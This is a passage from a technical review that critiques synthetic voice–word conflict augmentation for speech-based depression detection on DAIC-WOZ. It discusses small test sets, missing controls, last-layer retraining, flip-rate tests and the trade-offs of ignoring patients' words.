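The published rates are consistent with a test set of 14 depressed and 33 healthy participants, with most rates averaged over five runs. On that basis, HAREN-CTC with CDoA correctly classified about 1.2 more healthy people and 0.2 more depressed people per run. When CDoA was used with NUSD, the detector found 2.4 more depressed people but wrongly flagged 1.6 more healthy ones.

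Without CDoA, the detectors performed close to chance, as their average accuracy showed earlier. Labelling a random 30% of these participants as depressed would give a macro-F1 of about 0.50, and even with CDoA the detectors scored only a little higher.

If every score is an average of five runs, the gain is about 2.4 standard errors for NUSD, 2.1 for DepAudioNet and 1.3 for HAREN-CTC. All three detectors improved, which is mildly encouraging. But these standard errors only measure how much results vary between training runs. All the runs used the same 47 people, and the results might differ with another 47.

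### Is CDoA better than FrAUG?

The evidence that CDoA beats generic perturbation is weaker than the evidence that it beats no augmentation. On DepAudioNet, FrAUG's 0.518 is only 0.008 below CDoA's 0.526, well within the spread of either. The two methods made different kinds of errors:

| Augmentation, DepAudioNet | Depressed people detected | Healthy people cleared | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
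| None | 34.6% | 66.7% | 50.7% |
| FrAUG | 62.9% | 49.5% | 56.2% |
| Mixup | 65.7% | 41.8% | 53.8% |
| CDoA | 41.7% | 67.4% | 54.6% |

FrAUG detected 50% more depressed people than CDoA did, and its average accuracy across the depressed and healthy groups was slightly higher. A screening service that wanted to miss as few patients as possible could reasonably prefer FrAUG. CDoA has the higher macro-F1 because most of the test participants are healthy and it correctly identifies more of them.

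Part of this difference may come from the threshold each detector used to classify people as depressed. Lowering the threshold usually detects more patients but also produces more false alarms. A measure that covers all thresholds, such as ROC-AUC, would have shown whether CDoA made the detector better at separating the two groups or only more likely to label people depressed.

Li and colleagues write that DepFlow "consistently outperforms all baselines across three distinct architectures", but they tested FrAUG only on DepAudioNet and SpecAugment only on HAREN-CTC. FrAUG was the strongest generic method on the one detector that had it, so running it on NUSD, where CDoA gained most, would have been especially useful. (NUSD takes a spectrogram too, so this should be possible.)

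The differences in gains between detectors don't fit the explanation that CDoA reduced reliance on words. WavLM's features contain much information about words, so HAREN-CTC is probably the detector best able to use them. It should therefore have had the strongest shortcut to lose and gained most, but it gained least. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the gains are uncertain and the test interviews presumably contain the same weak correlation as the training ones. However, the scores don't support the explanation either.

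### The voice-cloning baseline and a missing control

Li and colleagues also built a version of CDoA with their voice-cloning baseline, CosyVoice 2. Detectors trained on this version scored lower than those trained without augmentation in all three cases, by 0.023, 0.029 and 0.015. Li and colleagues conclude that DepFlow's gains "stem specifically from the targeted injection of depression-relevant acoustic cues" rather than from more data.

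The result shows that synthetic speech with mismatched words does not always help. If the cloned voices lost the signs of depression, their labels would be wrong for a detector that judges the voice, which could explain the lower scores.

But DepFlow, unlike the cloning system, was also fine-tuned on DAIC-WOZ, which probably makes its output more like those recordings in microphone, room and speaking style. The fine-tuning included the 35 development interviews, so DepFlow's speech may also carry information about people outside the training set. A fairer comparison would use DepFlow with the depression embedding switched off or set to the same value for everyone.

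An even more important control is missing. To find out whether the mismatch matters, Li and colleagues would need to generate DepFlow speech with matching words, so that depressed voices say gloomy things and healthy voices say cheerful ones, while keeping the speakers, severity settings and number of clips per participant the same. This would take little extra work because they already have a bank of negative sentences.

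If the congruent version raised NUSD's macro-F1 to 0.57, almost as high as the 0.577 from CDoA, the gain would have come from something the two versions share, such as more examples of severe depression or a better balance between the classes. If the score stayed at 0.51, CDoA's gain would have come from the mismatch. The present results are compatible with both outcomes.

### Synthetic speech with matching words

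Other researchers have deliberately built congruent synthetic speech, which also raised scores. Liang and colleagues used DepressGEN to add 48 synthetic patients to EATD, a corpus of 162 Chinese student volunteers, 30 of them depressed. This raised F1 on audio by 0.03, a relative gain of 4.6%, close to the 5% that CDoA gave HAREN-CTC.

The gain was much larger for a detector that used the transcripts, from 0.65 to 0.75. A detector that combined audio and text rose from 0.71 to 0.78. It reached 0.75 even with unfiltered synthetic audio, which didn't help the audio detector, so more than half of its gain probably came through the text. This makes sense if depressed students in EATD use gloomier words. From more examples of gloomy patients, the detector would then learn a rule that works on the test set but would fail for a patient who hides how they feel.

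Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Speech PTM, Text LLM, and Emotional TTS for Speech Emotion Recognition*, made the same choice for emotion. GPT-4 wrote sentences that expressed a given emotion, and a commercial speech system spoke them in the matching style. They reason that people would almost never say something sad in a happy tone. They then added 6,473 synthetic sentences to IEMOCAP's 5,531 recordings and tried several training schedules:

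| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real speech only | 64.52% |
| Real and synthetic speech mixed at random | 64.24% |
| Mixed, with gradient reversal to hide the origin | 64.88% |
| Synthetic speech first, then real speech | 68.20% |
| Synthetic speech added gradually, shortest clips first | 68.57% |

Random mixing, the approach Li and colleagues used for CDoA, did not help here, but changing the schedule improved results by four points. Accuracy peaked with half as much synthetic speech as real speech, then declined as more was added.

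The benefit also depended on starting with a weak recogniser. The one in the table used only the last layer of data2vec, a pretrained speech network. When Ma and colleagues used all the layers, accuracy reached 68.02% without synthetic speech and only 68.85% with it. A developer who sees a large gain from augmentation should therefore check whether a small improvement to the model would achieve the same gain.

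Neither study compares matched words with mismatched ones, and their corpora and measures differ from those of Li and colleagues. But both studies show that synthetic speech can raise scores by this much without any conflict between voice and words. An increase on an ordinary test set is therefore poor evidence that the conflict caused it.

### A cleaner comparison with images

SAGE, the image method by Luo and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of choosing what to generate. It clusters images using features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. On Waterbirds, images of landbirds on water tend to form their own small clusters because their backgrounds look alike.

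Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion to recognise a new code word for each cluster. They merged clusters whose code words had come to mean nearly the same thing. The generator produced as many new images as there were real ones, and each cluster's share was inversely proportional to its size after merging. A cluster of 25 images would receive ten times as many new images as a cluster of 250.

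They tested the method on three sets of photographs. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the correlated cue because only 6% of the blond people in the training set are men. In their version of MetaShift, the training cats are on sofas and beds, the training dogs are with benches and bicycles, and all the test animals are on shelves. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

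| Training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Real and generic synthetic | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Real and targeted synthetic | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Real and targeted synthetic, final layer retrained | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

The original Stable Diffusion generated the generic images from a prompt that named only the class, such as "a photo of a waterbird". There were as many generic images as targeted ones, but the generic images made almost no difference or did slight harm. The targeted images improved all three scores by four to six points.

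The generic and targeted images came from different versions of the generator, so the seven-point gap in worst-group accuracy between them on Waterbirds is only partly due to targeting. Luo and colleagues also tried the fine-tuned generator without the preference for rare clusters, so that its images kept the original mix of birds and backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 75.6%, so about five of the seven points came from fine-tuning the generator and about two from favouring rare clusters.

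The two-point difference is inconclusive, since accuracy after training on real images alone had a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs. The fine-tuned generator with the original mix is the closest image equivalent to DepFlow speech with congruent words. It achieved more than half of the gain over real images, so the corresponding control for DepFlow could matter a great deal.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.2% with no targeted images, fell to 65.9% with a quarter as many as real ones, returned to 73.2% with half as many, and improved only with the full amount. Some of this may again be random variation, since there is no obvious reason why a few extra images of rare combinations should do harm. Ma and colleagues found the opposite pattern in speech, where adding too much synthetic data did harm, so developers will have to find the right amount by experiment.

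### Retraining only the final layer

Most of SAGE's improvement came from its last step. A classifier turns an image into features, and its final layer adds them up after multiplying each by a weight. ERM often produces useful features for both the bird and the background but gives the background too much weight. Suppose a gull on land has a bird feature of +1 and a background feature of −1, and a positive total means "waterbird". With weights of 1 and 3, the total is −2, and the network misclassifies the gull as a landbird. If the background's weight falls to zero, the total is +1, and the network correctly classifies the gull as a waterbird.

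Deep feature reweighting, or last-layer retraining, makes this correction by training a new final layer on a small balanced set while the features stay frozen. Luo and colleagues generated such a set, with equal numbers of images from every merged cluster. Retraining the last layer of a network that had been trained only on real images raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 85.9% on Waterbirds, from 44.6% to 79.5% on CelebA and from 64.2% to 73.4% on MetaShift. Adding targeted images to the main training set then raised it by another four to six points.

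A developer who knows the cue doesn't need a generator for this step. Luo and colleagues list published results for two methods that use labels for the cue:

| Method | Cue labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.2% | 44.6% | 95.5% |
| SAGE | no | 89.5% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Group DRO | yes | 89.9% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| Last-layer retraining on real images | yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

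Both methods beat SAGE on the worst group and kept more of the average accuracy on CelebA, without generating any images. They also need much less computing, because they train only a single layer on a few hundred images. Adapting the generator took about 16 hours on graphics processors for Waterbirds and 128 for CelebA.

Luo and colleagues also report that generated images did better than real ones when they retrained the final layer on CelebA. The best result with generated images was 82.6%, compared with 62.8% for a balanced set of 728 real images. But they used a simplified procedure that drew the real images only once and left out a penalty on large weights. The full procedure reached 88.3%, so the low figure is due more to the simplified procedure than to the use of real images.

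The case for generating images is stronger when nobody has labelled the cue. Luo and colleagues retrained the final layer on equal numbers of real images from the clusters their algorithm found. This gave 80.8%, 69.0% and 67.9% on the three benchmarks, while the same number of generated images gave 85.9%, 79.5% and 73.4%. On skin photographs in which hair and gel bubbles were misleading cues, SAGE raised ROC-AUC from 38.9% to 57.8%. That is a big improvement, but it's still not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

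The fall in CelebA's average accuracy shows that improving robustness can reduce overall accuracy. Blond men make up only 180 of the 19,962 test images. If they were the worst group both times, SAGE classified about 74 more of them correctly. However, it made about 1,080 more errors in total. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which errors matter. A clinic might accept some extra false alarms to find depressed patients who use cheerful words, but it would need to know how many false alarms to expect.

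Last-layer retraining would be easy to try for depression, because Li and colleagues already have sentiment labels and enough real utterances for a balanced set. Interviews the network hasn't trained on would be better for this, since a network that has memorised its training examples may separate them without using the right features. But the method can only reweight features the network has already learned. A detector that performs close to chance may not have learned any useful features of a depressed voice, in which case a new final layer can't help.

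### Separate pathways for voice and words

Another alternative is to give information about the voice its own pathway through the model. Peng and colleagues did this in DAS, which they trained on 66 hours of ordinary emotional speech without adding conflict examples. One pathway uses Whisper, a speech recogniser, to represent the words. The other uses MingTok-Audio, which has to preserve how speech sounds because it compresses speech into a form that a synthesiser can use to rebuild it.

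DAS averages each pathway's features over short stretches of time and keeps the stretches with the largest values, 16 for the words and 8 for the voice. A small attention module then learns which of these to combine, and a classifier predicts one of seven emotions.

On TWIN-SER, the paper's benchmark of conflict clips, DAS was right 59.38% of the time. A simple classifier reached 47.26% using Whisper features alone and 29.24% using MingTok-Audio features alone. Concatenating the two sets of features, without the attention module, gave 53.65%, so about half of the 12-point gain over Whisper alone came from using both sets.

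The gain seems to be specific to the conflict clips. On Emo-Emilia and EmoDB, which contain no deliberate conflict, DAS scored 51.14% and 68.10%, while Whisper alone scored 50.50% and 68.84%. These results fit the explanation that the second pathway helps when the words mislead. But all the clips in TWIN-SER are synthetic, and MingTok-Audio comes from work on speech generation, so the second pathway might instead help with synthetic speech in general. Testing on the matched congruent clips suggested earlier would distinguish the two explanations.

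The 59.38% is probably also a little optimistic, because Peng and colleagues chose the number of stretches to keep that worked best on TWIN-SER itself. The other settings they tried scored between 55.21% and 58.59%. DAS misclassified all 61 clips expressing fear or disgust. The choice of components also matters. When CLAP, a network trained to match sounds with descriptions, replaced Whisper, adding MingTok-Audio slightly lowered accuracy, from 34.46% to 33.85%.

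A two-pathway model gives the detector better access to the voice, but the detector can still learn to rely on the words if they predict the label. For depression detection, a developer could train such a model on balanced real recordings and compare it with the same model trained on CDoA. This would show whether synthetic conflict examples add anything once the detector has better access to the voice.

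## Testing whether the model still relies on the cue

A detector can score higher on an ordinary test set by relying more on a shortcut, so a higher score doesn't show that the shortcut has gone. The test recordings usually come from the same source as the training recordings, and the cue accompanies the label in both. The paper *DAIC-WOZ* raises this concern about the high scores reported for systems that added the interviewer's prompts to their input.

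In depression detection, a model can earn many of these points from words. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, trained one detector on what DAIC-WOZ participants said and another on how they sounded. On the test set, the word-based detector had a macro-F1 of 0.631 and the voice-based detector 0.545. Sentiment is only weakly associated with the diagnosis in this corpus, but words also contain other information.

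Words can help detect depression and anxiety even when the topic isn't gloomy. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) used recordings of people talking about subjects such as a favourite holiday. A detector that used only the transcripts reached 68.3% sensitivity and specificity on more than 5,000 new speakers. An audio-only detector reached 69.7%, though it may have picked up some of the words too.

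Li and colleagues evaluated their detectors on the official DAIC-WOZ test set of 47 people. That set was not designed to contain conflict cases, and they report no separate conflict test. They write that their gains provide "converging evidence" of less reliance on linguistic shortcuts, "while not establishing causal proof". That caveat is right but too weak, because none of their detection scores measures reliance on words.

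### Fourteen depressed people

The organisers of a competition based on DAIC-WOZ originally withheld the test labels, so the number of depressed people in the test set takes some working out. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020) counts 31 depressed people in the training set and 12 in the development set. Li and colleagues' table lists 57 in the whole corpus, which leaves 14 in the test set. *Multi-Task Learning for Depression Detection in Dialogs* (2022) also splits the test set into 33 and 14, but mistakenly labels the 33 as depressed.

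With 14 depressed and 33 healthy people, changing one diagnosis moves sensitivity by 7.1 percentage points or specificity by 3.0. If a detector correctly classifies 6 of the depressed people and 23 of the healthy people, finding one more depressed person would raise its macro-F1 from 0.559 to 0.591, which is more than HAREN-CTC gained from CDoA.

Kang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their results by repeatedly resampling the test participants. Their best system, which combined words with the timing of the conversation, had a macro-F1 of 0.669 (95% interval 0.509 to 0.806) on 45 test sessions, after they excluded two with data problems. Comparing two systems on the same people is more precise, but the intervals for the gains over single detectors still included or touched zero. Adding timing to the words changed 18 of the 45 decisions, correcting 10 and introducing 8 errors, but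 the overall score reflects only the small net gain.

A somewhat larger test set doesn't solve the problem. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) compared 96 configurations on an extended version of the corpus with 56 test participants. The configuration that ranked first in cross-validation ranked 20th on the official test, and the one that ranked first on the official test had ranked 41st in cross-validation.

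### Four combinations and two swaps

A better test reports accuracy on each of the four combinations of voice and words. The two combinations in which voice and words conflict need separate scores because CDoA, as described, contains only one of them, and a detector trained on CDoA might improve only on that one.

Clips in different cells may also differ in speaker, length or recording quality. Changing one factor at a time avoids this. The developer holds the voice fixed, swaps the words and counts how many predictions change, then does the reverse:

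word-flip rate = pairs whose prediction changes with the words / all pairs with the same voice and opposite words

voice-flip rate = pairs whose prediction changes with the voice / all pairs with the same words and opposite voices

"Opposite" here means negative and benign words, or depressed and healthy voices. A detector that judged the voice perfectly would have a word-flip rate of 0% and a voice-flip rate of 100%, and one that followed only the words would have the reverse. A detector that labeled everyone healthy would score 0% on both, so a low word-flip rate alone doesn't show that a detector uses the voice.

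Changing the sentence will change some predictions even if the sentiment stays the same. The developer should therefore also swap one benign sentence for another as a control. If 12% of predictions change in the control and 15% change when the words become negative, sentiment has little effect.

*VowelPrompt* (2026) includes a voice swap of this kind for a language model that reads a transcript alongside written descriptions of how the vowels sounded. When happy utterances kept their words but received descriptions from sad ones, the share of "sad" predictions rose from 18.7% to 45.8%. The swap is unusually clean because it needs no synthetic audio. For audio models, EMIS allows both swaps because it has every sentence in every voice. TWIN-SER, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, contains only conflict clips, so it can't fill all four cells.

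### An example where accuracy rises and reliance doesn't fall

Suppose a developer has 100 sets of four clips. In each set, a depressed voice and a healthy voice both say the same negative sentence and the same benign one. Before augmentation, the detector follows the voice in 30 sets, follows the words in 40, and predicts "healthy" for every clip in the other 30. After augmentation, it follows the voice in 50 sets, follows the words in 40, and predicts "healthy" for every clip in the other 10.

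The developer also has an ordinary test set with the same correlation as the earlier four-cell example, so 80% of its clips are congruent. If the detector behaves the same way there, the results are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ordinary test set | 77% | 87% |
| Depressed, negative words | 70% | 90% |
| Depressed, benign words | 30% | 50% |
| Healthy, negative words | 60% | 60% |
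| Healthy, benign words | 100% | 100% |
| Word-flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Voice-flip rate | 30% | 50% |

Overall accuracy rises by 10 points, and accuracy on depressed voices with benign words rises by 20 points. The detector has improved, because it now recognises depression in 20 voices that it used to class as healthy whatever the words were. But changing the words still changes the answer in 40 sets, so even a higher score on conflict examples doesn't prove that reliance on the cue has fallen.

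The gap between the congruent and conflict cells within each class is also 40 points before and after. A developer without matched pairs can use that gap as a rougher measure. Either way, the test needs many speakers. With 100 sets from different people, the 95% interval for a word-flip rate of 40% runs from about 31% to 50%.

### What a flip rate can miss

A prediction flips only when the detector's score crosses a threshold, so a flip rate of zero can hide a large change in the score. In *CLASH*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of this in sarcasm detection. They made four versions of each recording: the original, one with flattened pitch and loudness but clear words, one with the original pitch but garbled words, and one with both changes.

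When the words were garbled, restoring the original pitch raised the sarcasm score of Qwen3-Omni, an audio language model, for 75% of the Mandarin clips and 82% of the English ones. But the model labelled every clip as not sarcastic, with or without the original pitch. The size of the increase barely separated sarcastic clips from sincere ones (ROC-AUC of 0.57 in Mandarin and 0.52 in English), so the model's reaction to pitch didn't help much with the task. A developer should report changes in the score as well as changes in the label, and check whether these changes are in the right direction.

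Length can also distort the comparison. In the English corpus, sarcastic clips averaged 5.8 seconds and sincere ones 4.5. The version with clear words beat the version with the original pitch by 0.299 in ROC-AUC, but balancing the durations cut this lead to 0.135. For depression, the two sentences in a word swap should be about equally long. The durations in a voice swap should not be equalised, because slow speech is a sign of depression and equalising would remove it.

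A low voice-flip rate can also mean that the swap left out the features the detector uses. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) changed the pitch and pauses of clips to see whether sarcasm predictions would flip. A set of changes derived from one model also flipped predictions by Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but a set made for Gemini had a flip rate up to 21 percentage points higher. The study also applied the changes in reverse to false alarms to see whether those predictions would flip back.

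When a model answers multiple-choice questions, the options should also stay in the same order in both halves of a pair. Otherwise, a model that tends to choose one position could flip its answer for reasons unrelated to the voice or the words. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), Qwen2-Audio chose the second of two options 63.6% of the time, although correcting for this hardly changed the study's overall result.

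### Why the test speech should come from somewhere else

Li and colleagues do not report a voice-swap test, though they could have run one with the clips they made to check DepFlow. This would have meant running their detectors on the healthy and severe versions and counting how often the prediction changed.

Even a high voice-flip rate on those clips would have been hard to interpret. A detector trained on DepFlow's speech may have learned artefacts that DepFlow produces at its severe setting. Test clips from DepFlow would have the same artefacts, so the detector could appear to rely on the voice and then fail on real patients. The image classifiers in *From Fake to Real* similarly did worse on real test images than on synthetic ones.

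A different generator avoids most of this problem but has artefacts of its own. When Sun and colleagues replaced their flattened recordings with neutral synthetic speech of the same words, Qwen3-Omni's share of "sarcastic" answers on the Mandarin clips rose from 14% to 31%, although it separated sarcastic from sincere clips about equally well with either kind of audio. Both halves of a pair should therefore come from the same source, because if one is a recording and the other is synthetic, the synthesis alone may change the model's answer.

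Abramenko and colleagues used voice cloning to remove differences in wording. They cloned the voices from 590 test utterances and had each clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. Their depression detector did worse on these clips but still picked up some signal, which can't have come from the choice of words. It may have done worse because it had been relying on the words, or because cloning removed some signs of depression.

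Human speech is the best test material. Depressed patients can read a cheerful paragraph and a gloomy one aloud, which changes the words but keeps the speaker and the illness the same. To keep the words the same and change the illness, healthy volunteers can read the same paragraphs, or the patients can read them again after recovery. Reading aloud differs from conversation. A cheerful text may also make the voice sound slightly happier, so if the model's prediction changes with the text in a few cases, it might be responding to the voice.

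Existing interviews allow a rougher test. Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to find stretches where participants talked a lot about symptoms of depression and stretches where they hardly did, then compared the two within each person. Text detectors' scores rose sharply when people discussed symptoms, while audio detectors' scores stayed nearly flat. This is only mildly reassuring about the audio detectors, because a detector that has learned very little will also give flat scores.

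### Measuring mismatch by degree

Flip rates count every mismatch as complete, but real mismatches vary in strength. In October 2026, Jing and Laban published a mismatch score that reflects this variation in ordinary recordings. GPT-audio made more errors on recordings with higher scores.

A link with errors doesn't prove that the conflict caused them, however. Jing and Laban showed this by giving models only the transcripts, so that there was no voice for the words to conflict with. They varied the reader, using either GPT-audio or a text-only model, GPT-5.2. The two models' accuracies differed by at most 1.5 points. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatch changed the odds of an error, with 95% intervals in brackets:

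| Transcripts only | GPT-5.2 | GPT-audio |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted sentences | 1.12 (0.91–1.37) | 0.78 (0.63–0.97) |
| *Friends* | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) | 1.06 (0.94–1.18) |
| Opinion videos | 1.23 (1.14–1.33) | 1.24 (1.14–1.35) |

On the scripted sentences, the direction of the effect depended on which model processed the words. A developer who used one model for transcripts and another for audio could mistake this difference for an effect of the voice. On the opinion videos, mismatch predicted errors about as well without the audio as with it. Harder transcripts in the mismatched clips seem at least as likely an explanation for these videos as Jing and Laban's, which attributes the penalty to combining two channels that disagree.

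The method could also miss a model's reliance on words. Jing and Laban trained simple classifiers on the same estimates of valence, arousal and dominance that they used to calculate mismatch. These classifiers were more accurate on the mismatched clips, because a large gap between words and voice helped identify the emotion. A depression detector is also a trained classifier, so its errors might not increase with mismatch even if it relies on words.

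For depression, a more direct test would be whether a detector misses depressed people more often as their words become more positive, and wrongly flags healthy people more often as theirs become more negative. If the detector relies less on words, both trends should weaken.

### Tracing the text inside a model

A flip rate doesn't explain why a voice has so little effect. The model may fail to register the voice, or it may register it and then follow the text anyway. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, also from October, tried to separate these possibilities. They tested six audio language models on recordings paired with a written claim about the speaker. In a conflict item, for example, the prompt described a happy voice as angry, but also warned that the description might not match the audio. On average, the models followed the false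 claim 78% of the time, or 86% with sarcasm left out. (These averages exclude SALMONN, whose results they had scored differently.)

A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of one model, Qwen2-Audio, identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the thirteenth layer of the audio encoder to the point where the sound enters the language model. By one estimate, the text influenced the model's answer about 18 times as much as the audio did. Amplifying the audio signal didn't help, and raising it to five times its normal strength ruined the model's performance.

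Weakening the text worked better. The researchers let the model answer in its own words and, in the middle layers, blocked the words it generated from drawing on the false claim. The share of answers that repeated the claim fell from 100% to 38% for emotion and 43% for gender. Accuracy rose when the claim was true, so the block hadn't simply damaged the model. In multiple choice, blocking only the direct link between the claim and the answer had no effect, apparently because the model had already copied the claim into its representation of the question.

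If a depression detector has a low voice-flip rate, this kind of tracing could show whether its features contain enough information about the voice for last-layer retraining to help. But finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A detector built on WavLM could still encode the sentiment of the words in its features after its predictions stopped depending on that sentiment.

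The study's evidence is also narrower than its conclusions. Banerjee and colleagues say the failure is not one of perception, but they trained their classifier to detect gender, which is much easier to hear than emotion. The conflicting text was a written claim in the prompt, so a model that learned to ignore such claims might still follow cheerful words spoken in a sad voice. They also tried a repair from *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) that copies activations from later layers into earlier ones. On 300 newly synthesised clips, it corrected 14 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. They suspect the original settings were too specific to the original audio, which is another reason to test with more than one generator.

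They suggest that multiple-choice tests may not detect repairs like theirs, but their results are a little more mixed. In multiple choice, preventing everything after the claim about emotion from drawing on it cut the share of answers that followed a false claim from 98% to 15%, but it also cut accuracy on matched items from 100% to 37%. Tests that count flips in an audio language model should probably include open questions as well.

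### When could a developer say that reliance has fallen?

The best evidence would come from recordings of people who appear in neither the detector's nor the generator's training data. The word-flip rate should fall towards the rate for swaps between sentences of similar sentiment, while the voice-flip rate holds steady or rises. Accuracy should improve in both conflict cells without a similar loss in the congruent ones, and the detector's scores should change less when the words change. These results should hold across several training runs. To attribute them to the mismatch, the developer would also need to show that training on congruent speech from the same generator has a smaller effect.

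In the invented example, the word-flip rate might fall from 40% to 15% and the voice-flip rate rise from 30% to 55%, while the detector still predicts "healthy" throughout 30 sets. Accuracy would then rise from 30% to 55% on depressed voices with benign words and from 60% to 85% on healthy voices with negative words. On the ordinary test set, this detector would score 82% and rank below the one that scored 87%, even though that one had not become any less reliant on words.

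## When breaking the correlation fails or does harm

A detector trained on conflict examples may serve patients worse than the one it replaced, even if its word-flip rate on real recordings has fallen and its voice-flip rate has risen, as intended. It may ignore words that were real evidence of depression, or rely on a different shortcut. If the synthetic examples varied only a few features, it may also have learned to ignore useful features that they left unchanged.

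### Gloomy words can be a symptom

A detector that ignores words loses evidence of depression. *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences*, a study of posts by new mothers, describes emotion words as one of the best-established markers of depression in language, supported by meta-analyses. Depressed people use more negative words and fewer positive ones. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found the same pattern in the speech of Korean patients, who also talked more about death and health and less about rewards.

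The loss from ignoring words could be large. Kang and colleagues combined three detectors on DAIC-WOZ, one for sound, one for words and one for the timing of the conversation, and chose the weights that worked best on the development set: 0 for sound, 0.3 for words and 0.7 for timing. The development set is too small to show that sound is useless, but teaching this system to ignore words would have removed one of the two sources it used.

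The case for ignoring words is that some patients choose them to hide how they feel. One participant in *On being and having* masked so well that their mother didn't believe the diagnosis. In *Exploring the nature of stigmatising beliefs about depression and help-seeking*, an interview study of 23 people, many said they could conceal their depression and did so to avoid bad reactions.

One of those 23 also claimed to "never sound unhappy" at work. If people who mask their words also mask their voices, training a detector to ignore the words and rely on the voice won't help, because it will still miss them. The method assumes that masking changes the words more than the voice. That seems plausible, since words are easier to control, but a developer should check it on recordings of people who say they hide their depression.

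### How common does masking have to be?

Suppose a voice-only detector is right about 70% of depressed people and 70% of healthy people, whatever they say. Another detector uses voice and words. It is right about 80% of healthy people and 80% of depressed people who speak openly, but only 30% of those who mask. These invented rates give the following results for 100 depressed and 100 healthy people:

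| Depressed people who mask | Depressed people found, voice only | Depressed people found, voice and words | All correct, voice only | All correct, voice and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 80 | 140 | 160 |
| 10% | 70 | 75 | 140 | 155 |
| 20% | 70 | 70 | 140 | 150 |
| 40% | 70 | 60 | 140 | 140 |
| 60% | 70 | 50 | 140 | 130 |

If fewer than 20% of patients mask, a model that uses the words misses fewer patients and makes fewer mistakes overall than one that doesn't. If more than 40% mask, it does worse on both measures. In between, it misses more patients but still makes fewer mistakes overall, because it raises fewer false alarms.

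Most places where a clinic would screen people have far more healthy people than depressed ones, so false alarms matter more to the total. Let p be the share of people who are depressed, and let c be the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed patient. With the rates above, using the words is better as long as the share of depressed people who mask is below

m* = 0.2 × [1 + (1 − p) / (c × p)]

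If 10% of people are depressed and a missed patient is as bad as 20 false alarms, the threshold is 29%. If a missed patient is only as bad as one false alarm, the formula gives 200%, so the developer should keep the words even if every patient masks.

The masking rate that matters is the one where the detector will be used, which may differ from the rate in the training data. An employee at a workplace health check, for example, may have much more reason to hide something than a volunteer in a research interview. Feder and colleagues' guarantee for independent training data concerns the worst case, in which the correlation can change arbitrarily. That protection is of little use if the correlation will hardly change.

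A developer can also weaken the correlation without removing it entirely. In the four-cell example, 80% of the depressed clips have negative words. If one in five depressed patients will mask their depression and always use benign words, that share should be 64%. Reaching it takes 125 new clips of depressed voices with benign words, compared with 600 new clips for full independence. The developer would then reweight the classes, because the depressed class has grown. The developer could also show clinicians separate scores for voice and words, since they would probably want to know about a patient who sounds depressed but talks cheerfully.

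### What the interviewer asked

Making sentiment independent of the diagnosis does not remove other clues to the diagnosis from the words. A depressed participant in E-DAIC, the extended version of DAIC-WOZ, said, "Therapy is useful." The sentence is positive, so it would count as benign, but it strongly suggests a history of treatment. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of reviews, lists "therapy" and "side effects" among the terms that signal depression in text. A detector that learns these words will mostly find people whom a clinician has already diagnosed.

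The interviewer's questions are an even stronger cue. Ellie asks many people whether they have been diagnosed with depression, but a "yes" leads to follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now". A model can learn to use the follow-up questions instead of the answers.

Burdisso and colleagues tested this in *DAIC-WOZ* by training text classifiers on only one side of the conversation. On the 35 development interviews, a Longformer (a language model for long documents) had a macro-F1 of 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's. Ellie's words from the second half of the interview, where most of the mental health questions come, were enough to reach 0.84, while those from the first half gave 0.60. A graph network, which relies more on individual keywords, scored 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's. Classifying people as depressed only when both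 versions of the graph network did so raised the score to 0.90, then the highest for any text-only system on this corpus.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias*, a follow-up by Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, extends the comparison to E-DAIC, where the interviewer is fully automatic, and to ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italian speakers. The table shows macro-F1 on development data, or averaged over five folds for ANDROIDS:

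| Corpus | Model | Participant's words | Interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The ANDROIDS result is surprising because the interviewers had been told to say as little as possible, yet the graph network relied mainly on their questions about family, work and the past week.

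The shortcut in DAIC-WOZ is real, but its size is less clear. How much it helps depends on the model and on a small number of people. The Longformer trained on Ellie's words scored 0.84 in the 2024 study and 0.73 in the 2026 one, on the same 35 people. On the test set it scored 0.53, compared with 0.68 for the version trained on participants' words, while the graph network did slightly better with Ellie's words (0.62 against 0.59).

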